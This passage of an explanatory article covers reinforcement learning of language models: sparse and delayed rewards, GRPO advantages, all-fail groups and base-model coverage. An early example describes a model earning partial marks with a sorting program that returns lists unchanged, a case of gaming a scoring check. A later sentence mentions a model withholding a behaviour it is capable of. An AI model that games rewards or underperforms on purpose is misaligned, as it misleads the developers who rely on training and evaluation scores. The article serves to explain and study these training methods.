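# Sparse and delayed rewards and deceptive local optima in reinforcement learning of language models

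## How a language model is trained on reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making highly scored behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after they have learned to predict text, chiefly to improve mathematics, programming and work that takes many steps with software tools. The method strengthens what a model already does, so a good behaviour has to occur by chance before training can make it common. This dependence on chance causes several problems. A reward is *sparse* when very few of the model's likely answers earn it, and *delayed* when it arrives many steps after the decisions that earned it. A *deceptive local optimum* is a behaviour that the reward steers training towards, and that is better than its likely alternatives but worse than the best one. For instance, a model learning to write a sorting program might earn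 partial marks for one that returns every list unchanged, because some of the test lists were already in order. Further training would then make such programs more common.

The core mathematics dates from 1992, but its large-scale use on language models is recent. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human preferences in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 with the first successful use of a newer variant, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. The rest of the industry soon adopted it.

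### Prompts, rollouts and scores

Training repeats a short cycle, often thousands of times. The training program picks a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model writes several complete answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token with some randomness. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and the training program then updates the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) attributes the strength of this cycle in reasoning tasks to automation, since software can generate many candidate solutions, check them and use the results directly in the next update.

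A *rollout* is one complete sampled attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or action. The *policy* is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The *base model* is the model at the start of reinforcement learning. It has usually already had other kinds of training.

Much of the older theory comes from games and robotics, where an agent acts, the world changes, and a reward may follow every action. Language model training often treats the whole answer as one action and gives it one score, which researchers call a bandit problem. Models that run code or browse the web, however, make a sequence of separate decisions, as agents in games and robotics do.

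The score can come from a simple comparison. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a program extracts the model's final answer and awards 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, developers use unit tests, which run the model's program on known inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. Usually the program gets 1 only if it passes every test, though some set-ups give a score proportional to the number passed. No such check can tell whether an explanation of an economic concept is clear, so developers train a *reward model*, a separate network that learns from human comparisons between answers and assigns a score to new ones. A reward model can score almost any kind of writing, but its scores only approximate what people wanted. A single score at the end of a rollout is called an *outcome reward*, whatever its source.

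### The policy gradient

Training aims to maximise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for a prompt drawn from the collection $D$, and $y$ for a rollout. The probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$ is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the score is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and rollouts. When scores are only 0 or 1, $J$ is the success rate.

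To raise $J$, the training program needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space along which $J$ climbs fastest. The scoring procedure offers no help with this, since a comparison with the number 77 has no slope to follow. But the parameters affect $J$ only through the probabilities of the answers, and those do have slopes. For one prompt,

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

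The second equality uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ to turn a sum over every possible answer, which is too large to compute, into an average over answers the model gives. A modest number of rollouts is enough to estimate this average. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of methods REINFORCE and proved that the estimate is unbiased. Individual updates are noisy, but their average points along the true gradient.

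Moving the parameters along the vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ makes answer $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far they move. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient for an answer is the sum of the gradients for its tokens.

In one of Williams's examples, a unit outputs 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. After each trial, the rule changes the parameter that controls $p$ by $\alpha\,r\,(y-p)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size, $r$ is the reward, and $y$ is the output. If $p$ is 0.1 and only an output of 1 earns a reward, with $r=1$, the unit finds the rewarded output by random sampling in about one trial in ten. That trial moves the parameter by $0.9\alpha$, which raises $p$, and the other nine leave it unchanged.

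### Baselines, advantages and groups

Raw scores make poor weights. If a reward model gives one answer 10 and another 11, the formula pushes both up hard, and the useful information lies in the small difference between the two pushes. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, a typical score for that prompt:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

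As long as $b$ does not depend on the rollout being scored, subtracting it reduces the noise in the gradient without changing the gradient's average. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so giving every answer the same weight $b$ has no net effect: $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla\log\pi]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi=b\,\nabla 1=0$. The difference $r-b$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a rollout scored than the average for the same prompt. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

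The main algorithms differ partly in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), became the standard choice for training on human preferences. It normally gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts the eventual score from each point in the answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) objected that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation, and that it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

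The paper's alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, does without the value model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and takes the group's mean score as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In a group of eight rollouts where two succeed, the mean reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. Dividing these by the standard deviation, which is about 0.43, gives 1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure.

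| Successes | Mean | Success, before division | Failure, before division | Success, after division | Failure, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all succeed. Liu and colleagues considered this a bias and proposed removing the division in 2025. Lambert points out that a hard prompt with one lucky success may be the most valuable in the batch, and that it counts for less without the division. Both versions are in use. In either case, as *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) observes, a group whose rollouts all receive the same score has advantages of zero and produces no update, although sampling the rollouts still used compute.

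Strictly speaking, the group mean breaks the rule about baselines, because it includes the score of the rollout being judged. A variant called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out averages only the other rollouts. In the example with two successes, it gives advantages of 0.86 and −0.29 instead of 0.75 and −0.25. Every advantage grows by the same factor of 8/7, so switching to this variant has little more effect than slightly increasing the step size.

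GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a solution contains a mistaken line but still ends correctly, training therefore reinforces that line as much as the correct ones.

### Limits on each update and measures of progress

Training is *on-policy* when the rollouts behind an update come from the current version of the model, as the derivation of the gradient assumes. In practice, training is often only approximately on-policy, because developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch of rollouts and the machines that generate answers may be running a slightly older copy of the model.

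To account for the mismatch, PPO and GRPO divide each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. *Clipping* removes the incentive to move this ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the objective stops encouraging increases in a favoured token's probability above 60 per cent if it started at 50 per cent, or above 1.2 per cent if it started at 1 per cent. Rare tokens therefore gain little probability from any one batch, so some recipes raise the upper limit.

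A *KL penalty* discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the base model. It subtracts from the objective $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The penalty's use has declined. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, described a constant $\beta$ of 0.001 as the current standard, and Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, left the penalty out by default.

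*Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens or answers. For probabilities $p_i$ it equals $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is 0 when one option is certain and about 0.69 when two options each have probability 1/2.

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has a pass@8 of about 0.90, so roughly one in ten groups of eight attempts will contain no success. Qu and colleagues use pass@k to judge whether a batch of rollouts can supply any positive signal.

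### Grading answers instead of showing them

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by another model, and adjust the parameters to make those answers more likely. *DeepSeekMath* fits both methods into one formula, the average of a coefficient times $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, where the answers come from a fixed collection. GRPO samples answers from the policy and uses a coefficient that depends on the advantage.

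Training on fresh answers from a model as it improves can work better than training only on answers from the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two approaches by fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion parameters on its own correct solutions. They did about equally well early on, but the fresh solutions gave clearly better results later, once the improved model's answers had become different from the old ones. Training on a model's own current answers also seems to protect its existing abilities. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which reinforcement learning caused less forgetting of earlier tasks than supervised fine-tuning did, because it used the model's own current answers. Such answers already have some probability under the policy, so each update is a small adjustment.

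Reinforcement learning grades only the answers the model produces, which limits what it can teach. Supervised training can show the model a correct answer that it would never have produced itself. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the only correct answer to a prompt. A supervised dataset that contains this answer pushes the model towards it on every pass through the data, while reinforcement learning with eight rollouts per group would sample it about once in 125,000 groups.

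## Sparse reward: why little is learned when every attempt fails

Whether a reward is sparse depends on the model as much as on the task. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The model solved 1.3 per cent of the test problems in a single attempt before training and about 80 per cent afterwards. The problems and the scoring program stayed the same, but the reward was no longer sparse because the model had improved.

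Qu and colleagues call a problem hard for a given base model if its pass@k stays near zero even when k is large. They allowed up to 128 attempts. They let each attempt run to 32,000 tokens because a tight length limit cuts off long answers and can make a solvable problem look hard.

Sparse rewards are easy to confuse with three other kinds:

- A *binary* reward has only two values. A program that marks sums right or wrong gives a binary reward, but the reward is not sparse for a model that gets most sums right.
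- A *noisy* reward is sometimes wrong. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an example: by default, the scoring rule penalised every answer that ran past the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound. Leaving the cut-off answers out of training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 30 to 36 per cent.
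- With a *delayed* reward, the problem is timing: a programming agent may edit the wrong file at its third step and fail the tests only at its fiftieth. Another agent may pass the same tests nine times in ten, in which case its reward is delayed without being sparse.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

In an *all-fail group*, every rollout scores 0, so the mean and standard deviation of the scores are also 0 and GRPO's advantage formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set the advantages to zero. A higher learning rate cannot help, because it only multiplies zero by a larger number.

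The failures may still differ in useful ways. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines eight failed attempts by a model that could write and run code. Four used up their 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth was cut off after one failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the limit of eight turns, then settled on an algorithm that tracked the wrong quantities. A teacher could give different advice about each kind of mistake, but all eight attempts receive a reward of zero, so GRPO can't distinguish between them.

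The parameters can still change for reasons unrelated to the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training on 190 problems that a small Qwen model had either always solved or never solved in 512 attempts. The KL penalty, which only keeps the policy close to the reference model, dominated the updates. Learning on other prompts also changes the parameters, which all prompts share, so an unsolved problem may become solvable without ever having contributed to an update.

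### The chance that a group carries a signal

Suppose one attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability $p$. All $G$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all succeed with probability $p^G$. Neither kind of group carries a signal, so the chance of a usable group is

$$P(\text{signal})=1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the same derivation and shows that this chance is highest at $p=1/2$.

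| Success rate $p$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 94.2% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

When $p$ is very small, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains a success is roughly $Gp$. At $p=0.001$, about one in 63 groups of 16 contains a success, so finding one takes about 1,000 rollouts. Groups of 64 contain a success nearly four times as often but use four times as many rollouts, so a success still takes about $1/p$ rollouts.

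*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives that most groups give no gradient when the success rate is below about 8 per cent for groups of eight, or about 4 per cent for groups of 16. At the worst point in the paper's training, 85 per cent of groups gave no gradient.

The formula applies to a single prompt, so using it with an average success rate over many prompts can mislead. A model with an average success rate of 30 per cent might solve 30 per cent of the prompts every time and the rest never. No group would then carry a signal, although the table gives 99.7 per cent for a single prompt with $p=0.3$. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons, therefore recommends recording the share of groups with identical scores from the first training step.

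Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, found that this share ranged from about 30 to 99 per cent of each batch in two training runs. Such groups are common early in training, when the model fails at most problems, and again near the end, when it solves most of them every time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates 6,000 prompts and shows the share rising towards 100 per cent as the policy masters them. A high share late in training can therefore be a sign of success, and only the groups in which every attempt fails indicate sparse reward.

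Qu and colleagues measured how often a model fails every attempt at a problem. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-Math-17K, a widely used training set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. With up to 16,000 tokens per attempt, the model failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems. It may still have been able to solve some of these, since a problem with a success rate of 2 per cent will produce 32 failures in a row about half the time, and a longer token limit might have allowed some attempts to succeed. Even so, when the researchers trained the model on a set of hard problems alone, only about 6 per cent of them ever yielded a reward.

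Qu and colleagues tried adding a bonus for high entropy and, separately, loosening the clipping limit so that rare successes could have more effect. Both changes sharply increased entropy, but neither made appreciably more of the hard problems solvable. The hints they used, described in a later section, worked better.

### How long tasks make success rare

If a task has $n$ steps, each step goes right with probability $q$, and any mistake ruins the result, then the success rate is $q^n$. For ten steps at 50 per cent each, the success rate is about 0.1 per cent, as in the first row of the table. At 60 per cent each, it rises sixfold to 0.6 per cent, and at 90 per cent it reaches 35 per cent.

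Modest gains at each step would therefore make the reward much less sparse. But an outcome reward gives 0 to a rollout with nine correct steps out of ten, so training cannot reinforce those nine steps until some rollout gets all ten right. Real tasks also differ from this calculation because models sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which raises the success rate, and because one early error can make later ones more likely.

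### Tiny gradients even with perfect sampling

Unlimited sampling would not remove the whole difficulty. A language model turns internal scores $z_i$, called logits, into probabilities with the *softmax* function, $\pi_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Imagine a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, of which only answer $c$ earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is then the probability of that answer, $p=\pi_c$, and its exact gradient is

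$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_c}=p(1-p),\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial z_j}=-p\,\pi_j\quad(j\neq c)$$

Every component of the gradient contains the factor $p$, the probability of the correct answer. If $p$ is one in a million, the gradient is about one millionth as large as it would be under supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning maximizes $\log p$, and differentiating the logarithm divides by $p$, which cancels the factor.

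The gap becomes very large over a whole training run. The simplest case has two possible answers and one parameter, with training that follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. In this case, raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 1,000 units of training time with the expected reward and about 8 with supervised fine-tuning. As the starting value of $p$ gets smaller, the first time grows like $1/p$ and the second like $\log(1/p)$.

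Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a broader result for full networks and any bounded reward. For a prompt $x$, where $V$ is the expected reward and $L$ the length of the answer in tokens,

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\rVert\le 6L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the logits are to the parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. If nearly all likely answers get the same reward, $\sigma$ is small and the gradient must be small too, even if a much better answer exists.

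Razin and colleagues wanted to separate slow optimisation from bad luck in sampling, so they built classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the exact gradient. They first trained networks to spread probability over a few labels for each example. Then, for some examples, they rewarded a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training succeeded quickly.

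Raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature or adding an entropy bonus did not help on real text either. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.10, and each of these changes lowered it. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning reached 0.54, and it reached 96 per cent of that reward after a much shorter supervised phase on 1 per cent of the examples. These experiments used small, older models such as GPT-2 and T5, so the exact figures are less likely than the mathematics to hold for current systems.

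GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a lone success more weight, but this helps only when an attempt succeeds. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO's expected update shrinks in proportion to the probability of success, $p$, as $p$ approaches zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing by the average score instead, which brings the update closer to the supervised one as the number of rollouts grows. This method also makes no update when every attempt in a group fails.

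### Discarding groups without a signal

The usual response is to exclude such groups from updates. *DAPO* introduced *dynamic sampling*, in which the training program keeps drawing prompts and generating rollouts until it has a full batch of groups that each contain at least one success and one failure. The method was aimed mainly at all-correct groups, which became more common as the model improved and left fewer useful prompts in each batch. Adding dynamic sampling after the paper's other techniques raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50 per cent.

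Dynamic sampling needs many rollouts per update when the model rarely succeeds. In one run by Le and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base initially solved only about 2 per cent of the problems in a batch, so dynamic sampling drew about 50 prompts for each one it kept. It completed 32 updates, while ordinary GRPO completed 1,056 with about two-thirds as many rollouts. The model trained with dynamic sampling averaged 35.1 per cent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9 per cent for GRPO. When dynamic sampling was run for as many updates as GRPO, it used more than five times the rollouts and reached about the same accuracy, 49.6 per cent.

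Several methods try to reduce the computation needed to select prompts. *Act Only When It Pays* proposes predicting which prompts will give no signal and skipping them before any sampling, since a prompt that is uninformative in one pass through the data usually remains so in the next. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts of medium difficulty, which sped up early progress but left final accuracy no higher than the baseline. Such selection saves computation by training on problems the model sometimes solves, but it doesn't help with problems the model never solves.

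### Penalising failures

A different response is to give all-fail groups a negative advantage, so that training makes the failed answers less likely. The mathematics shows both why this can work and why it is weak. If every failed answer gets an advantage of −1, the average update is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y\text{ fails}\big]=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{1-p}$$

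because the probabilities of all the failing answers add up to $1-p$. On average, then, penalising failures does raise the success rate. But $\nabla_\theta\,p$ is the same tiny gradient as before. Each individual update is much larger than this average, and most of the probability it takes from one wrong answer goes to other likely answers, which are usually wrong as well.

Experiments with such penalties have given mixed results. Heckel and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles, mainly ones where the model must combine given numbers to make a target number. Their weightings favoured hard prompts and penalised groups in which every attempt failed. The best weighting reached about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for GRPO. Removing the penalty from one of these weightings made training less stable and the result worse, though still better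 than GRPO's.

On GSM8K, however, there were so many all-fail groups at first that they dominated the gradient, so the researchers switched the penalty off for the first 50 or 100 steps. Both models began with very low success rates, about 2.5 per cent on the puzzles and 1.3 per cent on GSM8K, so the starting rate alone may not explain the difference. In two other experiments, with models already competent from supervised fine-tuning, the new weightings neither helped nor hurt.

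Le and colleagues replaced the uniform penalty with one that varies from token to token. Their method, RL-ZVP (reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts), leaves ordinary groups alone and uses the entropy $H_t$ of the model's choice at token $t$ to set the advantage when all scores agree:

$$A_t=\begin{cases}\alpha H_t & \text{if every answer is correct}\\[2pt]-\alpha\,\big(\max_k H_k-H_t\big) & \text{if every answer fails}\end{cases}$$

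In a failed answer, tokens the model chose confidently get the largest penalties and the most uncertain token gets none. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the highest entropy in the answer is 2, a token with entropy 0.1 gets an advantage of −0.19. The rationale is that uncertain tokens often mark points where a solution could branch, and a heavy penalty there would discourage the model from taking routes worth trying again.

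RL-ZVP raised average accuracy from 31.1 to 33.9 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 49.9 to 55.1 for one with eight billion. How much of this came from failures is less clear. The researchers took the method apart on the smaller model, using three benchmarks:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.79% |
| RL-ZVP on all-fail groups only | 47.25% |
| RL-ZVP on all-correct groups only | 47.75% |
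| RL-ZVP on both, without entropy weighting | 46.88% |
| Full RL-ZVP | 49.90% |

Learning from all-fail groups alone added less than half a point, and most of the gain appeared only when the method used both kinds of group. The gain also depended on $\alpha$, and at 0.05 or 0.3 the method did no better than GRPO. All-fail groups may have mattered more for the larger model, which at first solved fewer than 5 per cent of problems per batch, but the researchers did not measure the separate effect of each kind of group on that model.

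*Beyond Entropy* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a token's entropy does not show whether the token was right. It proposes using an estimate of each token's correctness instead. When both methods were used to train only on groups with zero advantage, the correctness-based method did better by an average of 3.2 per cent.

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares RL-ZVP with a method that fine-tunes on a stronger model's solutions to the hardest questions. On a 0.8-billion-parameter model, RL-ZVP scored 29.0 on text tasks and 45.8 on image tasks, while the other method scored 28.1 and 46.9. In this comparison, penalties drawn from failures alone did about as well as training on worked solutions.

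### When an unsolved problem is first solved

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model is close to solving a problem it has always failed. They define the *time to first positive* as the first training step at which an evaluation on that problem contains a correct rollout, or infinity if none ever does.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps, with eight rollouts per problem at each step. Failed answers to problems that the model later solved tended to have higher entropy near the beginning than failed answers to problems that stayed unsolved. To measure this, they took the exponential of the entropy at each token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens, and divided its average over the first fifth of an answer by its average over the whole answer. An answer that averages three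 plausible next tokens over its first fifth and two overall has a ratio of 1.5.

The researchers also restarted training from one checkpoint and compared two continuations that differed only in their random sampling. The one with more early uncertainty did better on their measures, but by a very small margin:

| Averages over three runs | More early uncertainty | Less early uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
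| Training problems newly solved | 120 | 117.67 |
| Training problems no longer solved | 116 | 102.67 |
| Mean time to first positive | 1.213 steps | 1.225 steps |

The continuation the researchers called good also lost more problems, so its net gain was about 4, against 15 for the other. Chance probably accounts for many of these changes. A problem with a steady success rate of 1 per cent has a 47 per cent chance of being solved at least once in the 64 attempts used here, so it could switch between solved and unsolved without any learning. Two continuations are too few to show that early entropy causes success. A separate test on programming problems found a weak but consistent link. Given one problem that the model solved at the next step and one that it did not, the entropy measure ranked them correctly about 61 per cent of the time.

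Zhu and colleagues turned the signal into a training method, Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization (NAPO). In each all-fail group, NAPO rescales the ratios to run from 0 to 1 and uses the negative of each as the advantage, so the failure with the most early uncertainty gets the largest penalty. They argue that penalising a confident answer has little effect, because softmax gradients are close to zero for tokens chosen with near certainty, and that an uncertain answer is easier to redirect. RL-ZVP does the opposite, penalising confident tokens and sparing uncertain ones. Although NAPO penalises whole answers and RL-ZVP single tokens, their designers disagree about where a penalty is most useful.

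With 256 attempts per problem, NAPO solved 80.0 per cent of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 70.0 per cent for GRPO. On AIME 2025, NAPO solved 53.3 per cent and GRPO 46.7 per cent. Each competition has 30 problems, so NAPO solved three more in 2024 and two more in 2025. With a single attempt per problem, NAPO scored slightly higher than GRPO on AIME 2024 (29.9 per cent versus 28.3) and slightly lower on AIME 2025 (12.2 per cent versus 13.5).

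Which failures are penalised appears to matter. When every failed answer received the same advantage of −0.1, the share of AIME 2024 problems solved within 256 attempts was 17.5 points lower than with NAPO, and with −1 it was 30 points lower. Both gaps are larger than NAPO's lead over GRPO, so the uniform penalties probably did worse than no penalty. The researchers repeated the evaluation for the −0.1 comparison four times but not the training, so the differences could partly reflect luck in individual runs. NAPO's results were mixed on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it beat GRPO on AIME 2024 by 37.8 to 33.3 per cent with 256 attempts but lost on AIME 2025 by 13.3 to 20.0.

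## Coverage: what the base model must already be able to do

Whether the model gets a first success on a problem during training depends largely on how likely the base model was to solve it. *Coverage* is how much probability the base model gives to the answers that training should reach. It can be adequate even when the success rate is low. If the base model finds a certain proof once in 500 attempts, that is often enough for a training run that makes thousands of attempts at it, but once in a billion would be too rare.

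### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage with a ratio:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, and $\pi^\star$ is the target policy, which maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. $\sup$ means the largest value over all prompts and answers. If the target policy gives a proof a probability of one half and the base model gives it one in two million, the ratio for that proof is one million.

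The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model before a good one appears by chance. A reward of 0 or 1 shows why. The target policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the ratio for a correct answer is

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

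When $\beta$ is small, the last term of the denominator dominates and the ratio is close to $1/p$, the average number of attempts needed for a first success. With $p=0.001$ and $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is about 957 and the target policy is right 96 per cent of the time. Doubling $\beta$ lowers the ratio to 129, but only because the target policy is then right just 13 per cent of the time.

The coefficient measures the worst case, so a single badly covered prompt can make it enormous. A model with a very large coefficient may therefore still learn most of its training problems.

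### The cost of drawing answers and the cost of scoring them

Foster and colleagues count the answers a learning algorithm draws from the model separately from the answers it sends for scoring. The distinction matters when scoring is slow or expensive, for instance when a person must read each answer. The algorithm can then draw many answers and send only a few.

Their analysis makes two main assumptions. One is that every policy has a *linear softmax* form:

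$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\beta^{-1}\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle\big)$$

The features $\phi(x,y)$ are a fixed list of $d$ numbers describing the answer, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. This is similar to training only the last layer of a language model. The other assumption is that the algorithm can discover answers only through a *sampling oracle*, which returns a random answer from the model on request.

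Under these assumptions, an algorithm can learn from few scores even when coverage is poor. An earlier method, XPO, adds a bonus for exploring. The number of scores it needs grows like $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall from the best policy, and does not depend on coverage. However, nobody knows how to carry out XPO's optimisation step efficiently. Simpler methods, which sample from the current policy and score the results, can need about $C_{\text{cov}}$ scores.

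Running time does depend on coverage. For rewards that differ by at most 1, Foster and colleagues proved that an algorithm must either score at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C_{\text{cov}}\big\}$$

With many features and a weak penalty, the two exponentials are very large, so the coverage coefficient sets the bound. The proof uses a problem with one good answer, which the algorithm doesn't know and to which the base model gives very little probability. The algorithm can find this answer by trying different weights until a policy favours it, which takes a number of tries exponential in $d$, or by drawing about $C_{\text{cov}}$ answers from the base model. The theorem bounds the number of samples, so it does not depend on unproved conjectures about which problems are hard for computers.

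Foster and colleagues also designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose running time depends on coverage about as weakly as the bound allows. It draws many answers from the base model and at first requests scores only for pairs whose features differ enough from those it has already scored. The number of scores it needs does not depend on coverage, while the number of answers it draws is proportional to the coverage coefficient, multiplied by other factors. Coverage therefore affects the step that usually takes more compute in mathematics and programming, where a program can often score answers quickly.

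The theorem applies less directly to ordinary training, which usually changes every layer of the model and therefore the features. Its hard case also has only one prompt, so it leaves out how training on other prompts might help.

### Coverage one step at a time

Coverage can be good for each step of an answer but poor for the whole answer. Suppose the base model takes each correct step with probability 1/2 and the target policy always takes it. The ratio of the target policy's probability to the base model's is 2 at every step, but for a 20-step answer it is $2^{20}$, or about one million.

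Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm's running time can depend on the ratio for single steps, which may be exponentially smaller than the ratio for whole answers. This also requires that the target policy have the linear softmax form at every step and that the algorithm be able to restart from partial answers it has already visited. The algorithm learns the last step first and works backwards, storing informative partial answers to restart from. A step can be a single token or a longer passage, such as a lemma in a proof. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept because the algorithm is otherwise much less efficient than SpannerSampling.

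Standard GRPO does not get this benefit because it samples every answer from the beginning and scores only the final result. Restarting from a partial answer is easy when that answer is just text, as in a mathematical solution, but harder when an agent has already sent an email or changed a live database.

### The argument that training only sharpens

Many researchers have made a broader claim: that reinforcement learning only *sharpens* a language model, so that it gives more often the good answers it could already give. The argument has two premises:

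1. Training reinforces only answers that the model samples.
2. A problem that the base model cannot solve yields no successful samples.

On this view, training teaches the model nothing new, and all the improvement comes from problems the base model could already solve some of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning also give no learning signal. Training would also have nothing to reinforce if a model was capable of a behaviour but withheld it.

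The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the two premises do not state. The first is that reinforcing a sampled answer has no useful effect on answers the model did not sample. The second is that the model keeps sampling from the same range of answers as the base model, even after thousands of updates. Most objections to the argument dispute one of these assumptions.

### The pass@k crossover

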